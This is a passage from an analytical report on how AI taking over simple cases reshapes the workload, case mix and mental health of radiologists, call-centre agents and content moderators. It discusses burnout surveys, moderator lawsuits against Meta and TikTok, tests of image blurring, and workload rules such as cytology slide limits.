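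The two groups differed in many ways, so Liu and colleagues weighted the answers to make the groups more alike in age, hospital, workload and other characteristics.

| | AI users | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burned out, before weighting | 42.9% | 37.3% |
| Burned out, after weighting | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| Emotionally exhausted, after weighting | 35.4% | 33.2% |
| Detached, after weighting | 18.4% | 18.1% |
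| Median images read per day, before weighting | 131 | 100 |
| Median images read per day, after weighting | 120 | 112 |

Liu and colleagues' main result is an odds ratio of 1.20 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.30). AI users therefore had 20% higher odds of burnout after adjustment, which is not the same as being 20% more likely to be burned out. The weighted burnout rates differ by 2.3 percentage points, or about one extra burned-out radiologist in every 43. Those rates alone give an odds ratio of 1.10, and the 1.20 comes from a model that makes further adjustments.

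The link was stronger for radiologists who used AI consistently (odds ratio 1.39) than for those who used it regularly (1.17). It was also stronger among radiologists with a low opinion of AI or little knowledge of it, for whom regular use had an odds ratio of 1.55, compared with 1.10 among those who accepted AI more readily.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that AI use was linked to more burnout particularly among radiologists with a high workload, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among consistent users, the odds ratio was 1.73 at low workload, 1.24 at medium and 1.60 at high, so it did not rise steadily with workload. A test of whether workload strengthened the link was not statistically significant.

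### Why the survey can't show which came first

The same answers could be explained equally well by burnout leading radiologists to use AI. Of the 2,675 radiologists who were burned out, 48% used AI, compared with 43% of the 4,051 who weren't. Exhausted radiologists may have turned to AI for help, as Alibaba's agents said they did during busy periods, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The unadjusted odds ratio is 1.26 whether burnout or AI use is treated as the outcome. The stronger link among consistent users doesn't settle the matter either, since the most exhausted radiologists may have used AI the most.

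Busy hospitals may also be more likely to buy AI. Before weighting, AI users worked a median of 45 hours a week and non-users 40, and 79% of AI users were at top-level hospitals, compared with 43% of non-users. Weighting reduced these differences but didn't remove them all, as the table shows for images per day, so some of the remaining gap in burnout may come from workload.

Adjusting for workload could also hide part of AI's effect. Suppose a hospital buys AI and then expects each radiologist to read 20 more images a day. AI would have caused the extra work, and comparing radiologists with equal workloads would leave out the resulting harm. If the radiologists were already reading more images before the purchase, the adjustment would be right. Finding out which happened requires data from before and after the purchase.

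A second Chinese survey, by Fang and colleagues, found that radiologists who had used AI for longer were less burned out. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, review both surveys and suggest that how long people had used the software may partly explain the difference. Frequency and duration of use are different measures, so both results could be true. Using AI all day may be tiring, but less so after several years of experience. Radiologists who hated the software may also have stopped using it, leaving mostly contented long-term users.

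Neither survey shows what happens when AI removes easy cases. Liu and colleagues asked how often radiologists used AI to interpret images, but that software usually helps with scans that the radiologist must still read. If AI caused the extra exhaustion, the reason could be the work of checking the software's suggestions rather than a harder mix of cases.

### Whether normal scans are a rest

Parikh and Lexa argue that radiologists need normal scans. In breast screening, radiologists can read large batches without interruption, and the many normal images let them "recalibrate and remember normal anatomy". They also use normal scans to teach trainees. A radiologist who spent all day on highly complex studies, such as scans of brain tumours after surgery, might suffer more stress.

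One part of this argument has more support than the other. The laboratory studies described earlier show that people change their threshold for reporting a target when targets become more common, so a radiologist who rarely sees a normal scan may well judge doubtful scans differently. Parikh and Lexa cite no study showing that normal scans are restful. They say only that complex work all day "may cause stress". Reading hundreds of normal mammograms in a row could also be tedious. The relief may depend on whether normal scans are mixed with hard ones or read in a separate batch. A survey could ask about this, but none of these did.

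Losing normal scans could also reduce radiologists' pay. In many US practices, pay depends on a measure of output that, according to Parikh and Lexa, doesn't account for how complex each case is. At the German reading times, a radiologist reads about 71 average mammograms an hour, but only 54 if the AI closes those it tags as normal. With a fixed fee per mammogram, hourly income would fall by 24%. A radiologist could make up the difference only by working faster or longer, and high workload is a well-established risk factor for burnout.

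Parikh and Lexa also point to legal worries. In a survey of 675 European radiologists, 41% expected radiologists to be legally responsible for an AI system's mistakes, and another 41% expected them to share responsibility with the manufacturer. If AI closed scans it judged normal by itself, a radiologist might have less work but still worry about being blamed for a cancer in a scan they never saw.

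### Moderators' distress and how much they see

Surveys of content moderators measure depression and trauma more often than burnout. OSHwiki, an encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety and health agency, summarises this research. In one study of 160 moderators who worked with extreme material, more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, although a dedicated wellbeing service reduced some of the effects. Across studies of commercial moderation, between 25% and 50% of moderators had scores indicating clinical depression or moderate to severe distress.

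These rates may be too low, because poor mental health is a common reason for leaving the job and surveys usually miss people who have left. They could also be too high if distressed moderators are more willing to answer. Comparing moderators with one another is more informative. Those who more frequently see disturbing content are more distressed and have more symptoms of secondary trauma, which people can develop from witnessing what happened to others.

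This pattern suggests that AI could harm moderators if it exposes them to more disturbing posts, but, as with abusive contacts, a larger share of such posts doesn't necessarily mean a larger number. If a moderator reviews 400 posts a day, of which 20 are disturbing, and AI takes 200 mild ones, the moderator still sees 20 disturbing posts. If the employer fills the free time with another 200 posts from the filtered queue, the number rises to 40. The number could also fall if software removes the most obvious violence before anyone sees it.

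Time to recover may matter as well as the number of disturbing posts. Moderators often have seconds to decide and must meet hourly quotas, so they may have no time to recover between bad posts. Mild posts used to provide some of that time. OSHwiki adds that the software that assigns work can give some moderators much more disturbing material than others. A company could use its assignment records, rather than anyone's memory of what they saw, to check whether those moderators become more distressed.

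Moderators' working conditions make the cause of their distress harder to identify. Many have low pay, insecure contracts and constant monitoring. If the moderators with the worst contracts also review the most disturbing posts, part of the apparent effect of seeing those posts may be due to their contracts.

### Separating case mix from everything else that changed

None of these surveys isolates the effect of a changed case mix. Doellgast and O'Brady asked about call length, monitoring, fear of layoffs and calls per day, but their report relates each one to stress separately. The later model by O'Brady and Doellgast includes both call length and monitoring but omits fear of layoffs and the number of calls. Liu and colleagues adjusted for working hours and the number of images, but not for monitoring or fear of job loss. The Korean survey compares workplaces before and after AI, so its results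 reflect everything that changed in between.

Job insecurity is an especially likely confounder, a separate cause that can create or exaggerate a link between two other things. A chatbot that takes half of an agent's contacts gives the agent good reason to fear for their job. In a 2024 Korean survey across many industries, workers rated their concern about losing their job to AI within ten years at 65.3 out of 100, according to Daum's *Survey on AI introduction at work shows more negative impact on workers*. In the 2017 US survey, about half of agents already thought new technology was likely to lead to layoffs at their call centre, and those who feared layoffs were more stressed.

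Comparing the US surveys of 2017 and 2023 wouldn't solve the problem, because many agents started working from home in between. *Spatial Control, Precarity, and Union Resistance in Digital Remote Work*, which draws on interviews, focus groups and a survey in the US and Canada, found that employers' control over where people work could make jobs less secure. O'Brady told Isaacs (2026), in *Angry callers, complex calls*, that AI leaves agents with more complex calls and angrier callers, and that companies now also scrutinise every detail of agents' work.

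A more promising design compares calls taken by the same person. NYU Tandon's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted* describes a study in which 18 agents at a South Korean city government's call centre rated their stress on a five-point scale after every call for a month, producing more than 7,400 ratings. An agent's contract, manager and fear of layoffs hardly change between two calls on the same afternoon, so they can't explain why one call is more stressful than the other. Researchers could use such ratings to test whether a simple call lowers stress after a dispute, and whether a fifth dispute in a row is more stressful than the first.

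Ratings after each call measure short-term stress, but burnout develops over months. To measure burnout, researchers could give the same agents a standard questionnaire several times while their company introduces a chatbot one site at a time. If the company kept its monitoring, targets and calls per agent the same and guaranteed everyone's job throughout, a rise in exhaustion at each site after the chatbot arrived would be hard to explain any other way.

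## Interviews, press reports and court cases

Questionnaires cover only what researchers think to ask about. Workers who describe the job in their own words sometimes mention tasks that no survey lists, and they can explain what made a call or a video hard to handle. But most people who speak publicly have something at stake, such as a compensation claim or a job they want back, and so do the companies that answer them.

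### Calls from customers' AI assistants

In November 2026, a customer service representative at a South Korean bank began getting phone calls from AI assistants acting for customers. The Korea Times' *When AI fails, women in Korea are left to pick up the pieces* (2026) calls her Kim Ji-hyun, a pseudonym. At first she got about one such call a week, but within two weeks she was getting two or three a day.

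The difficulty is that for some requests, such as setting up automatic payments for a company, the bank must confirm that it is dealing with the actual customer. The assistant offers to confirm this itself, and Kim explains at length why it can't. The assistant then says the customer is too busy to talk and asks the bank to phone them. Kim leaves her queue waiting and makes the call.

The customer's AI created the extra work in these cases, which the bank's own AI neither sorted nor escalated. A security rule requires a person to do this work, however simple the request. One request now takes two calls. If the bank's software logs them separately, it will show two contacts of ordinary length, and mean handling time may not rise. One possible benefit is that a customer whose software waited in the queue will be calmer when Kim phones.

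Two or three calls are still a small part of the roughly 48 contacts that an agent handles in a shift at the invented contact centre described earlier. But Kim's estimate implies at least a tenfold increase in two weeks, and a contact centre that plans staffing from last year's records would not have allowed for it.

### Angrier callers and longer calls

Kim also estimates that customers show irritation about three times as often as they did before Korean call centres began giving routine enquiries to AI, about three years ago. Some are already shouting when they reach her.

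Selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase, since in the invented contact centre it could not even double the share of abusive contacts. So either the automated systems are making customers angry, or Kim remembers the past as calmer than it was. The Korean union federation's survey gives some reason to doubt her memory, because workers reported only 18% more complaints a day, though a customer can be irritated without complaining. The Korea Times was also writing about the burden AI places on women, so it had more reason to quote an agent whose job had got worse than one who had noticed no change.

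She also observed that customers who finally reach a person are reluctant to hang up, because they fear they won't get through again. This observation doesn't depend on her remembering a number. The reluctance would make calls longer even when the problem is simple and the customer is polite. A manager looking at the call logs could easily mistake the longer calls for a sign of harder cases.

Kim Ae-ra, a researcher at the Korean Women's Development Institute, told the newspaper that AI is creating "patchwork labor" by splitting jobs into small tasks and leaving people to piece together the fragments it can't handle. In care work, AI can check whether a patient has taken their medicine or got out of bed, but a person still has to comfort the patient and deal with complaints. This resembles the fragmented work that Simkute and colleagues described in government offices. Kim's account is an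 interpretation rather than a measurement, and a care worker who no longer has to check on pills might have more time to comfort people.

In North America, Sean O'Brady, who co-wrote the call-centre surveys described earlier, told Isaacs that a high number of agents are on medication and that more are taking stress leave. He gave no figures. O'Brady argues for stronger union rights, and his business school published the interview under a headline about how collective bargaining protects workers.

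The medication claim is hard to interpret without an earlier figure, since more than half of the US agents in the 2017 survey already felt burned out every day. A rise in stress leave would be better evidence of change. But leave also depends on workers' rights, so the same strain could raise absence at a company with good sick pay and resignations at one without it.

O'Brady also said that companies make it harder to reach a person, and that agents have to help keep customers away by repeatedly telling callers to use the automated systems. An agent may end up recommending the chatbot that has just failed to help the caller.

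Language models produce transcripts of calls, so a manager who wants to dismiss someone can look up every error that person has made. Workers presumably make more errors on long, angry calls than on password resets. If so, a harder mix of cases makes monitoring more threatening, just as it makes targets harder to meet.

### Facebook moderators in Kenya

The most serious harm on record comes from content moderation. Between 2019 and 2023, the outsourcing company Sama employed people in Nairobi to review Facebook posts. Of the 185 former moderators who are suing Meta and Sama, 144 volunteered for a psychological assessment by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that Kanyanya found severe post-traumatic stress disorder in 81% of those he assessed.

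The first video Trevin Brownie saw as a moderator showed a man killing himself while a small child played beside him, according to The Star's *‘No job for humans’* (2023). *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that an Ethiopian moderator it calls Wabe opened a video of a massacre in his country's civil war and recognised the victims as friends he had grown up with. He asked for a five-minute break, and his supervisor refused.

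Wabe's account points to a risk in matching posts to reviewers by language and subject knowledge, as Meta does. Matching should lead to better decisions, but it also means that people who review posts about a war are likely to come from the country where it is happening. Wabe's video would count the same as any other in a tally of disturbing posts per shift.

The claimants would gain from a diagnosis, and their lawyers filed the medical reports, but self-selection can't fully explain the result. About 117 claimants had severe PTSD, or 63% of the total even if everyone who skipped the assessment was well. If all 117 were among the 260 moderators Sama laid off in 2023, at least 45% of that workforce was seriously ill.

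The cause is harder to establish. Losing the job may have added to the distress, and some moderators had suffered greatly before they took it. Wabe, for example, had been tortured and imprisoned in Ethiopia. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) reports that Kanyanya nevertheless concluded that moderating Facebook was the main cause. Diagnoses from one office can't support the much broader claim by Foxglove, a British non-profit that backs the case, that the work gives lifelong PTSD to almost everyone who does it.

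Meta would not comment on the medical reports because of the court case. It told Stockwell that its contracts with outsourcing firms cover counselling, training and fair pay, and that moderators can blur graphic images or view them in black and white.

All of this happened before Meta's latest AI systems, so the diagnoses can't show that those systems made the work worse. But Facebook's software was already removing near-certain violations in 2020, so these moderators were handling what an earlier generation of AI had left. Their illness is evidence of how much harm such material can do to the people who review it.

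The court records also show that exposure can increase without any new software. Odongo reports that Sama first gave moderators 70 seconds for each item and later 50. Over an eight-hour shift without breaks, that change raises the number of items from 411 to 576, so with the same mix of posts, moderators would see 40% more disturbing ones. One moderator, under the name Yaro, described feeling like "just a machine doing tasks every 50 seconds". Many moderators had also signed confidentiality agreements that kept them from telling a therapist what was making them ill.

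### Who answers for the moderators' case mix

Much of the litigation so far has been about whether the moderators can sue Meta in Kenya. Nothias (2026), a researcher at New York University, recounts the cases. Meta argued that it had no base in Kenya and did not employ the moderators directly. A Kenyan judge ruled that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they worked in Meta's software, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed the claims to proceed.

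The judge's reasoning matters for anyone who works for a contractor on the cases that automation leaves. The contractor sets the shifts and provides the counselling, but the company that owns the software decides which posts reach people. If only the contractor were liable, that company would have little legal reason to make the mix of posts safer.

In April 2026, the court ordered a Meta director and several people who had given statements for Sama to face cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators dispute the director's statement that the review system had no surveillance features. At that point, the court had not yet heard the substance of the claims. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that campaigners were still calling for compensation in November.

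### The dismissed moderators at TikTok

Lynda Ouazar, who worked at TikTok in London for three years, said moderators protect the public from what the software misses, including pornography, terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*).

TikTok says automated technology accounted for more than 97% of the 188 million videos it removed in the second quarter of 2026. The rest could amount to 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day. The percentage leaves out every video that a moderator watched and decided to keep, so it doesn't show how much of the reviewing AI does.

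Ouazar is suing TikTok, along with three former colleagues. Their main job was to train moderators overseas and check their decisions, according to *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months* (2026) by Foxglove, which supports this case too. In September 2025, TikTok announced that a team of "AI Data Operations Specialists" would replace theirs. Foxglove says that the new job was almost identical apart from an "AI Element", and that TikTok turned down every union member who applied. If this description is accurate, the human oversight work continued under a new job title, and the dispute is about who was allowed to do it.

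An earlier claim concerns TikTok's London moderators. About 400 of them lost their jobs, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026). TikTok told them in August 2025 that their jobs were at risk, a week before they were due to vote on forming a union. In *TikTok faces legal action over moderator cuts*, the company calls the claim baseless and says the cuts are part of a global reorganisation that takes advantage of new technology.

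Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* cites internal documents from May 2025 in which TikTok planned to keep human moderators in London until at least the end of the year because some categories needed human judgement. Julio Miguel Franco, a moderator, says the company wants to move the jobs to countries where it can pay people less, though TikTok's software could have improved faster than expected.

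The complaints in the press releases are mostly about speed, surveillance and a lack of mental health support. Moderators watched thousands of videos a day and sometimes had only six seconds to decide on one, while software penalised them if they stopped using the mouse. Some reported vertigo and memory loss. Neither release includes a claim that the videos became worse as AI took over more of the work, so the TikTok cases provide little evidence about the selection effect.

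Similar disputes elsewhere in Europe make it hard to tell how many jobs AI has replaced. The Irish Times reports in *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) that TikTok planned to cut its workforce there by about 300 overall, after creating 320 new posts. Dan Israel reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026) that TikTok and Meta are moving some of the work out of Ireland and Spain as well as automating it.

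In Barcelona, a contractor laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), a union wants a court to cancel the layoffs. The union calls the layoffs retaliation because more than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay discrimination. The larger unions had agreed to the redundancy package.

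### Skeleton teams and Meta's error rate

Meta employees told the Guardian that moderation teams had shrunk to "skeleton teams", Harrison Dupré reports. One had repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem before discovering that Meta had disbanded them. Someone with a difficult case then has nobody to ask. The employees also said that the AI misunderstands nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected.

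These employees may want to protect their jobs, but they also risked those jobs by talking to a newspaper. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

Both sides could be right, because an AI could make fewer mistakes overall but more on the hard posts. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes on a set of test posts, 60 on straightforward posts and 40 on posts that depend on irony or dialect. If the AI makes 30 mistakes on the straightforward posts and 57 on the others, it makes 13% fewer mistakes in total but over 40% more on the posts that employees are worried about. Angry users would appeal some of those mistakes, and the reduced teams would have to sort them out. Meta could settle the question by publishing its results for each language and type of violation.

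Meta (2026) had reported much more impressive figures in March. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, it said its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. This was probably one of the company's best results, and the November average gives a better idea of overall performance. The comparison also depends on how much time the reviewers had, since software that beats someone with 50 seconds per post might not beat the same person with five minutes.

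### Fewer people exposed, or worse exposure for those who stay

The Kenyan testimony is also the strongest argument for automation, because if software can reliably recognise a video of a murder, nobody needs to watch it for a living. Meta says its new systems will take over work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content", and that it will rely less on outside contractors.

But Meta also uses language models to take posts out of the review queue when it is sure that they break no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The posts left for people are therefore more likely to be violations. Since AI takes both gruesome and harmless posts out of moderators' work, the mix they see depends on which kind it removes faster.

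Suppose 100 moderators each review 400 posts a day, 20 of them disturbing. AI then takes over 90% of the mild posts, which is the share of all review tasks that Meta aims to automate, according to Hutchinson. The company keeps only enough moderators to review the remaining posts at 400 a day each.

| Share of disturbing posts that AI takes | Disturbing posts left for people each day | Moderators needed | Disturbing posts per moderator each day |
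| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before AI) | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 12 | 83 |
| 90% | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| 95% | 100 | 10 | 10 |

In the second row, 88 people no longer have to see such material, and total exposure halves. But each of the 12 who stay sees four times as much as before. If harm rises in proportion to exposure, this is a large improvement overall. If most people can cope with 20 disturbing posts a day but not with 83, the company may have replaced 100 tolerable jobs with 12 that make people ill. The surveys of moderators don't show how steeply distress rises with exposure.

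The company could also keep 50 moderators and give each of them 96 posts a day. Each would still see 20 disturbing posts but have far more time for every decision. This would take about four times as many people as in the second row, and neither Meta nor TikTok has shown any sign of wanting to pay for them.

The table is also based on the assumption that jobs disappear when a company cuts them. If TikTok moves moderation from London to a cheaper country, the number of people exposed may not fall. Leaving the job may not be enough for those who are already ill, as the Kenyan moderators still had symptoms at least a year after they stopped. In June 2023, a Kenyan judge issued an interim order for Facebook to provide them with medical and psychiatric care. Meta later agreed to mediation, which collapsed that October, and the moderators' lawyer accused the company of using it to stall.

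## Tests of ways to protect the people who take the remaining cases

Compensation comes after people become ill, so employers and regulators have also looked for ways to prevent the harm. Most experiments test ways to make disturbing material less vivid. Changing which cases people get, or how many, would address the problem more directly but has been tested much less.

### Blurred and greyscale images

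The most realistic test took place at Google. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, gave working moderators ordinary images for two weeks and modified ones for the next two. The 76 who switched to greyscale reported more positive feelings than before. The 37 who switched to blurred images reported fewer positive feelings and found the blur frustrating, even though they could see the original by hovering over it. Neither change reduced negative feelings. Everyone saw the ordinary images first, so the moderators may have felt better with greyscale because they expected to.

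*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) compared six ways of showing images to workers recruited online. Each worker classified three sexual, three violent and three harmless images. Some saw a blur they could not remove. Others could adjust a strong blur with a slider, click to clear part of it permanently, or hover the mouse to clear part of it briefly.

| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel emotionally drained by this work |
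| --- | --- | --- |
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | −11.5 points | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | −26.9 points | 19% |
| Strong blur, slider | No clear difference | 36% |
| Strong blur, click | No clear difference | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover | No clear difference | 18% |

Fixed blur made people much less accurate. With the hover design, people were as accurate as with no blur, took about as long, and expected the job to be less exhausting. That last result needs caution, because only about 12 of 30 people without blur and about 7 of 38 with hover expected exhaustion, and they were imagining a whole job after looking at nine images. The click design hid just as much at the start but got the worst score, so an awkward tool may cancel out the benefit of seeing less.

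A larger experiment found no benefit from showing images in greyscale or blurring them. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026) randomly assigned 309 people to judge 32 images, 24 of them disturbing, in ordinary, greyscale or blurred form. The task worsened people's mood and raised their anxiety by about the same amount in all three groups. Afterwards, people read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind, which happened no less often with modified images. People who saw blurred images said they had put a lot of effort into imagining the details, which may be why blurring didn't help.

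In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. Ordinary images were the choice of 70%, and about half of those people said they wanted to judge accurately. Most people who chose greyscale, and about half of those who chose blur, said the format had softened the images, but their mood and anxiety changed about as much as everyone else's. People who chose greyscale or blur may have been more sensitive to begin with, so the first experiment, which assigned formats at random, is better evidence that these tools did not work.

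Accuracy was almost perfect in every format, but the test was too easy to show much. It used 14 violations that nearly everyone recognises, and the researchers had already excluded participants who got more than three wrong. Moderators whose software removes the obvious violations are left with unclear posts, where a hidden detail could change the decision.

*Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) found that blurring cut negative feelings by 26% on average but also made the images much harder to interpret. Lewitzka and Takarangi suspect that earlier studies found benefits partly because people who see both versions of an image can guess which one should upset them less.

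People can also believe that a tool protects them when measurements show no effect. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a system that hides the target of a hateful comment and softens the offensive words, and lets moderators click to see the original. Eighty people, in four groups, moderated comments for a fictional news site. Those who saw softened comments rated them as less hateful and described the system as a buffer. They were as accurate as the control group, but also as tired and upset afterwards. With about 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but a company should not rely only on asking moderators whether they like such a tool.

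Employers have good reason to offer moderators a blur they can lift, because it costs little and does not seem to slow them down. They have much less reason to count it as protection, because even the Google test gave moderators modified images for only two weeks, and none of these experiments measured whether moderators developed burnout or post-traumatic stress disorder over time.

### The price of returning easy cases

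A company could also give workers a calmer mix of cases. OSHwiki recommends alternating disturbing posts with neutral ones, capping the hours spent on the worst material, and letting reviewers skip a post without penalty. There appear to be no trials in which an employer returned easy cases to a random group of workers and measured their exhaustion. The mixed job at Alibaba comes closest to such a trial, but nobody there measured well-being.

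The staff time required is easier to estimate. In the invented contact centre described earlier, agents spent 90% of their time on hard contacts after the chatbot arrived. To lower that to 80%, the company would have to send 165 simple contacts back to them, which would take 660 minutes, or 31% of the time the chatbot had saved. The company could instead give agents those 660 minutes as paid breaks.

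| | After the chatbot | 165 simple contacts returned | Same time given as breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid time | 5,040 minutes | 5,700 minutes | 5,700 minutes |
| Share of contact time spent on hard contacts | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Extra break per eight-hour shift | None | None | 56 minutes |
| Abusive contacts per shift | 7.8 | 7.6 | 6.9 |

For the same money, breaks reduce agents' exposure to abuse more than returning some simple contacts to them does, because some simple contacts are abusive too. But returned contacts keep agents in practice and give trainees something to learn on. They may also be restful in a way that breaks aren't, or they may just add work. A trial would need to compare both options with an unchanged group. Testing only returned contacts against no change could not show whether agents needed easy work or only less hard work.

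### Rotation between tasks

Rotation has more research behind it, though mostly on other kinds of work. *More Hype Than Substance?* (Mlekus and Maier, 2021) combined 56 studies of people who moved between jobs or between tasks within a job. Rotation was associated with less stress and burnout, but the correlation was only −0.13, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation between people. The correlation with job satisfaction was stronger, at 0.27.

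Companies traditionally rotate people between tasks to relieve monotony, but the cases that AI leaves may be exhausting rather than monotonous. A dispute agent who moves to simple contacts for an hour might benefit more than a factory worker who moves between two repetitive tasks. *New work situations call for familiar work design methods* (Mlekus, Lehmann and Maier, 2022) tested task rotation in work supported by digital technology, but its participants read descriptions of jobs and predicted how they would feel, so it provides little evidence of how rotation affects exhaustion.

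Rotating moderators spreads disturbing posts across more people but doesn't reduce the number of posts. It therefore reduces total harm only if people can tolerate a few such posts a day but not many.

### Breaks after hostile contacts

More than 70% of the US call-centre workers surveyed by Doellgast and O'Brady said they did not have enough time between calls, and those with shorter breaks reported more stress. A break after each hostile contact would give agents time when they need it most. In the invented contact centre, a five-minute break after each of the 82 abusive contacts would take 410 minutes in total, adding about 8% to the agents' working time.

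*When Heroes and Villains Are Victims* (2020) provides indirect support for breaks. Among parking officers and hospital nurses, rudeness from the public was less strongly linked to emotional exhaustion in those who stepped away from the task. Nurses who stayed on the task but withdrew from it mentally were more exhausted. No one was assigned to take breaks, so people who could step away may also have had better managers or quieter shifts. But if the pattern is causal, reducing effort after an angry transcript, as some of Alibaba's workers did, protects an agent less than a real break does.

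What people do during breaks may matter less than companies hope. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) tested whether pleasant images reduce moderators' stress. Park and colleagues report that the images had no positive effect on people who had been reading sexist, racist and threatening text. In a different experiment, pleasant videos did help people who labelled footage of car accidents.

Contact centres could test break schedules in a randomised trial. In *Sustainable Reduction of Sleepiness through Salutogenic Self-Care Procedure in Lunch Breaks*, researchers studied sleepiness by randomly assigning call-centre agents to lunch breaks with or without 20 minutes of muscle relaxation and following them for six months. Another experiment, *Can music with prosocial lyrics heal the working world?*, had agents rate callers' anger every hour and their own exhaustion every day for three weeks. An employer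 could use the same ratings to compare agents who get a break after each hostile contact with agents who get the same total break time at fixed times. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) calls for similar trials with moderators, including trials of software that adapts the pace of the work.

### Planted test cases

Breaks may protect workers, but they do little to solve the other oversight problem, which is that people who check closed cases almost never find an error. Airport screeners have the same problem because very few bags contain a bomb or a gun. Many countries therefore require *threat image projection*, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners who spot the picture learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

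Threat image projection could reduce the prevalence effect in two ways. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, planting threat images makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback on their performance, which real threats are too rare to provide. But airports use the system mainly to train and monitor staff, so its long use does not prove that screeners miss fewer real weapons. Experiments with probe trials address that directly, testing whether the "probe benefit" depends on feedback and whether it extends to targets that look different from the planted ones. For AI oversight, the second question is harder, because a hospital can plant only images of cancers it already knows about, and the cancers in cases the software wrongly closed may look quite different.

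Greater vigilance also takes time. Suppose a hospital planted known cancers among the mammograms that AI had closed, until cancers made up 1% of the pile. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, radiologists who adjusted fully to that rate would miss about 15% of the AI's overlooked cancers instead of 72%. But they would flag about 7% of healthy women instead of 0.1%, or roughly 700 extra healthy women for each extra cancer found. A second reader could check these flags before the hospital alarmed anyone with a recall, but that would take many hours.

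Those figures hold only if radiologists treat planted cases like real ones. The benefit will be smaller if radiologists learn to recognise the planted cases or relax after finding the day's test. Planted posts would also add to the disturbing material that content moderators see, so a company would do better to use violations such as scams, which are easy to miss but not gruesome.

### A daily limit that counts harder slides as more work

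A US rule adjusts cytotechnologists' workload when software changes their work. Cytotechnologists examine slides of cells, such as cervical smears, for signs of cancer. US regulations allow each person to screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. Software on newer equipment picks out the areas of each slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. The cytotechnologist looks at those areas first and examines the whole slide only if something seems wrong.

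In 2010, the Food and Drug Administration and the federal agency that oversees laboratories, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, clarified how to count such slides, because laboratories were unsure how to treat one that a person had looked at twice. A slide counts as half if the person checks only the selected areas, and as one if the person examines all of it without them. If the person does both, it counts as one and a half. When every slide starts with the selected areas, the limit is therefore:

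maximum slides per day = 100 ÷ (0.5 + share needing a full review)

A person may screen up to 200 slides if none needs a full review, 125 if 30% do, and 100 if half do. Counting every slide as half a slide would have allowed 200 even when 60 needed a full review, a workload that counts as 160 slides under the new method.

Of the rules and guidance described here, only this one automatically lowers the permitted number of cases when the mix gets harder. It is crude, because a full review of a confusing slide counts the same as a full review of a clear one. The limit may also be too high. The American Society of Cytopathology, a professional body, later warned that the official limits for software-assisted screening could lead people to miss more disease, and recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides per person per day.

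A contact centre could apply the same principle to performance targets. If each hard contact counted as three simple ones, agents at the invented contact centre would not miss their targets just because a chatbot had taken the short calls. The company would save less labour than it might have hoped, but it would lose only the savings that came from counting all contacts equally.

### Practice without the tool

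People can lose skills they no longer use, and limits on workload do not prevent this. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked airlines in a safety alert to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions were suitable. It warned that constant use of automatic systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly when something went wrong. In 2022, it issued guidance that also recommended opportunities to practise.

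The alert was advisory, and its effect is hard to judge. In 2016, the US transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly equipped to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. If pilots' mental skills fade faster than their hand control, as the simulator study by Casner and colleagues suggested, they would also need to practice navigating without the usual displays.

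The colonoscopy studies do not show whether regular work without AI preserves doctors' skill, because none of them assigned some doctors to planned practice without AI and compared them with doctors who had no such practice.

Practice without AI could also affect patients, and the Norwegian results suggest that any harm depends on the doctor's experience. The experienced doctors there gained nothing from AI, so they could have worked without it with little harm to patients. If AI caused the whole rise in the less experienced doctors' detection rate, then in 100 practice examinations at their original level of skill, they would find something in about eight fewer patients. A hospital could avoid most of this harm by having doctors search alone first and then showing them the AI's marks, though that would take longer.

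When AI closes cases itself, switching it off means sending people some of the cases it would have closed. Returning easy cases to make the work calmer is the same intervention, so one trial could examine its effects on both exhaustion and skill.

### Customer abuse laws in South Korea and Japan

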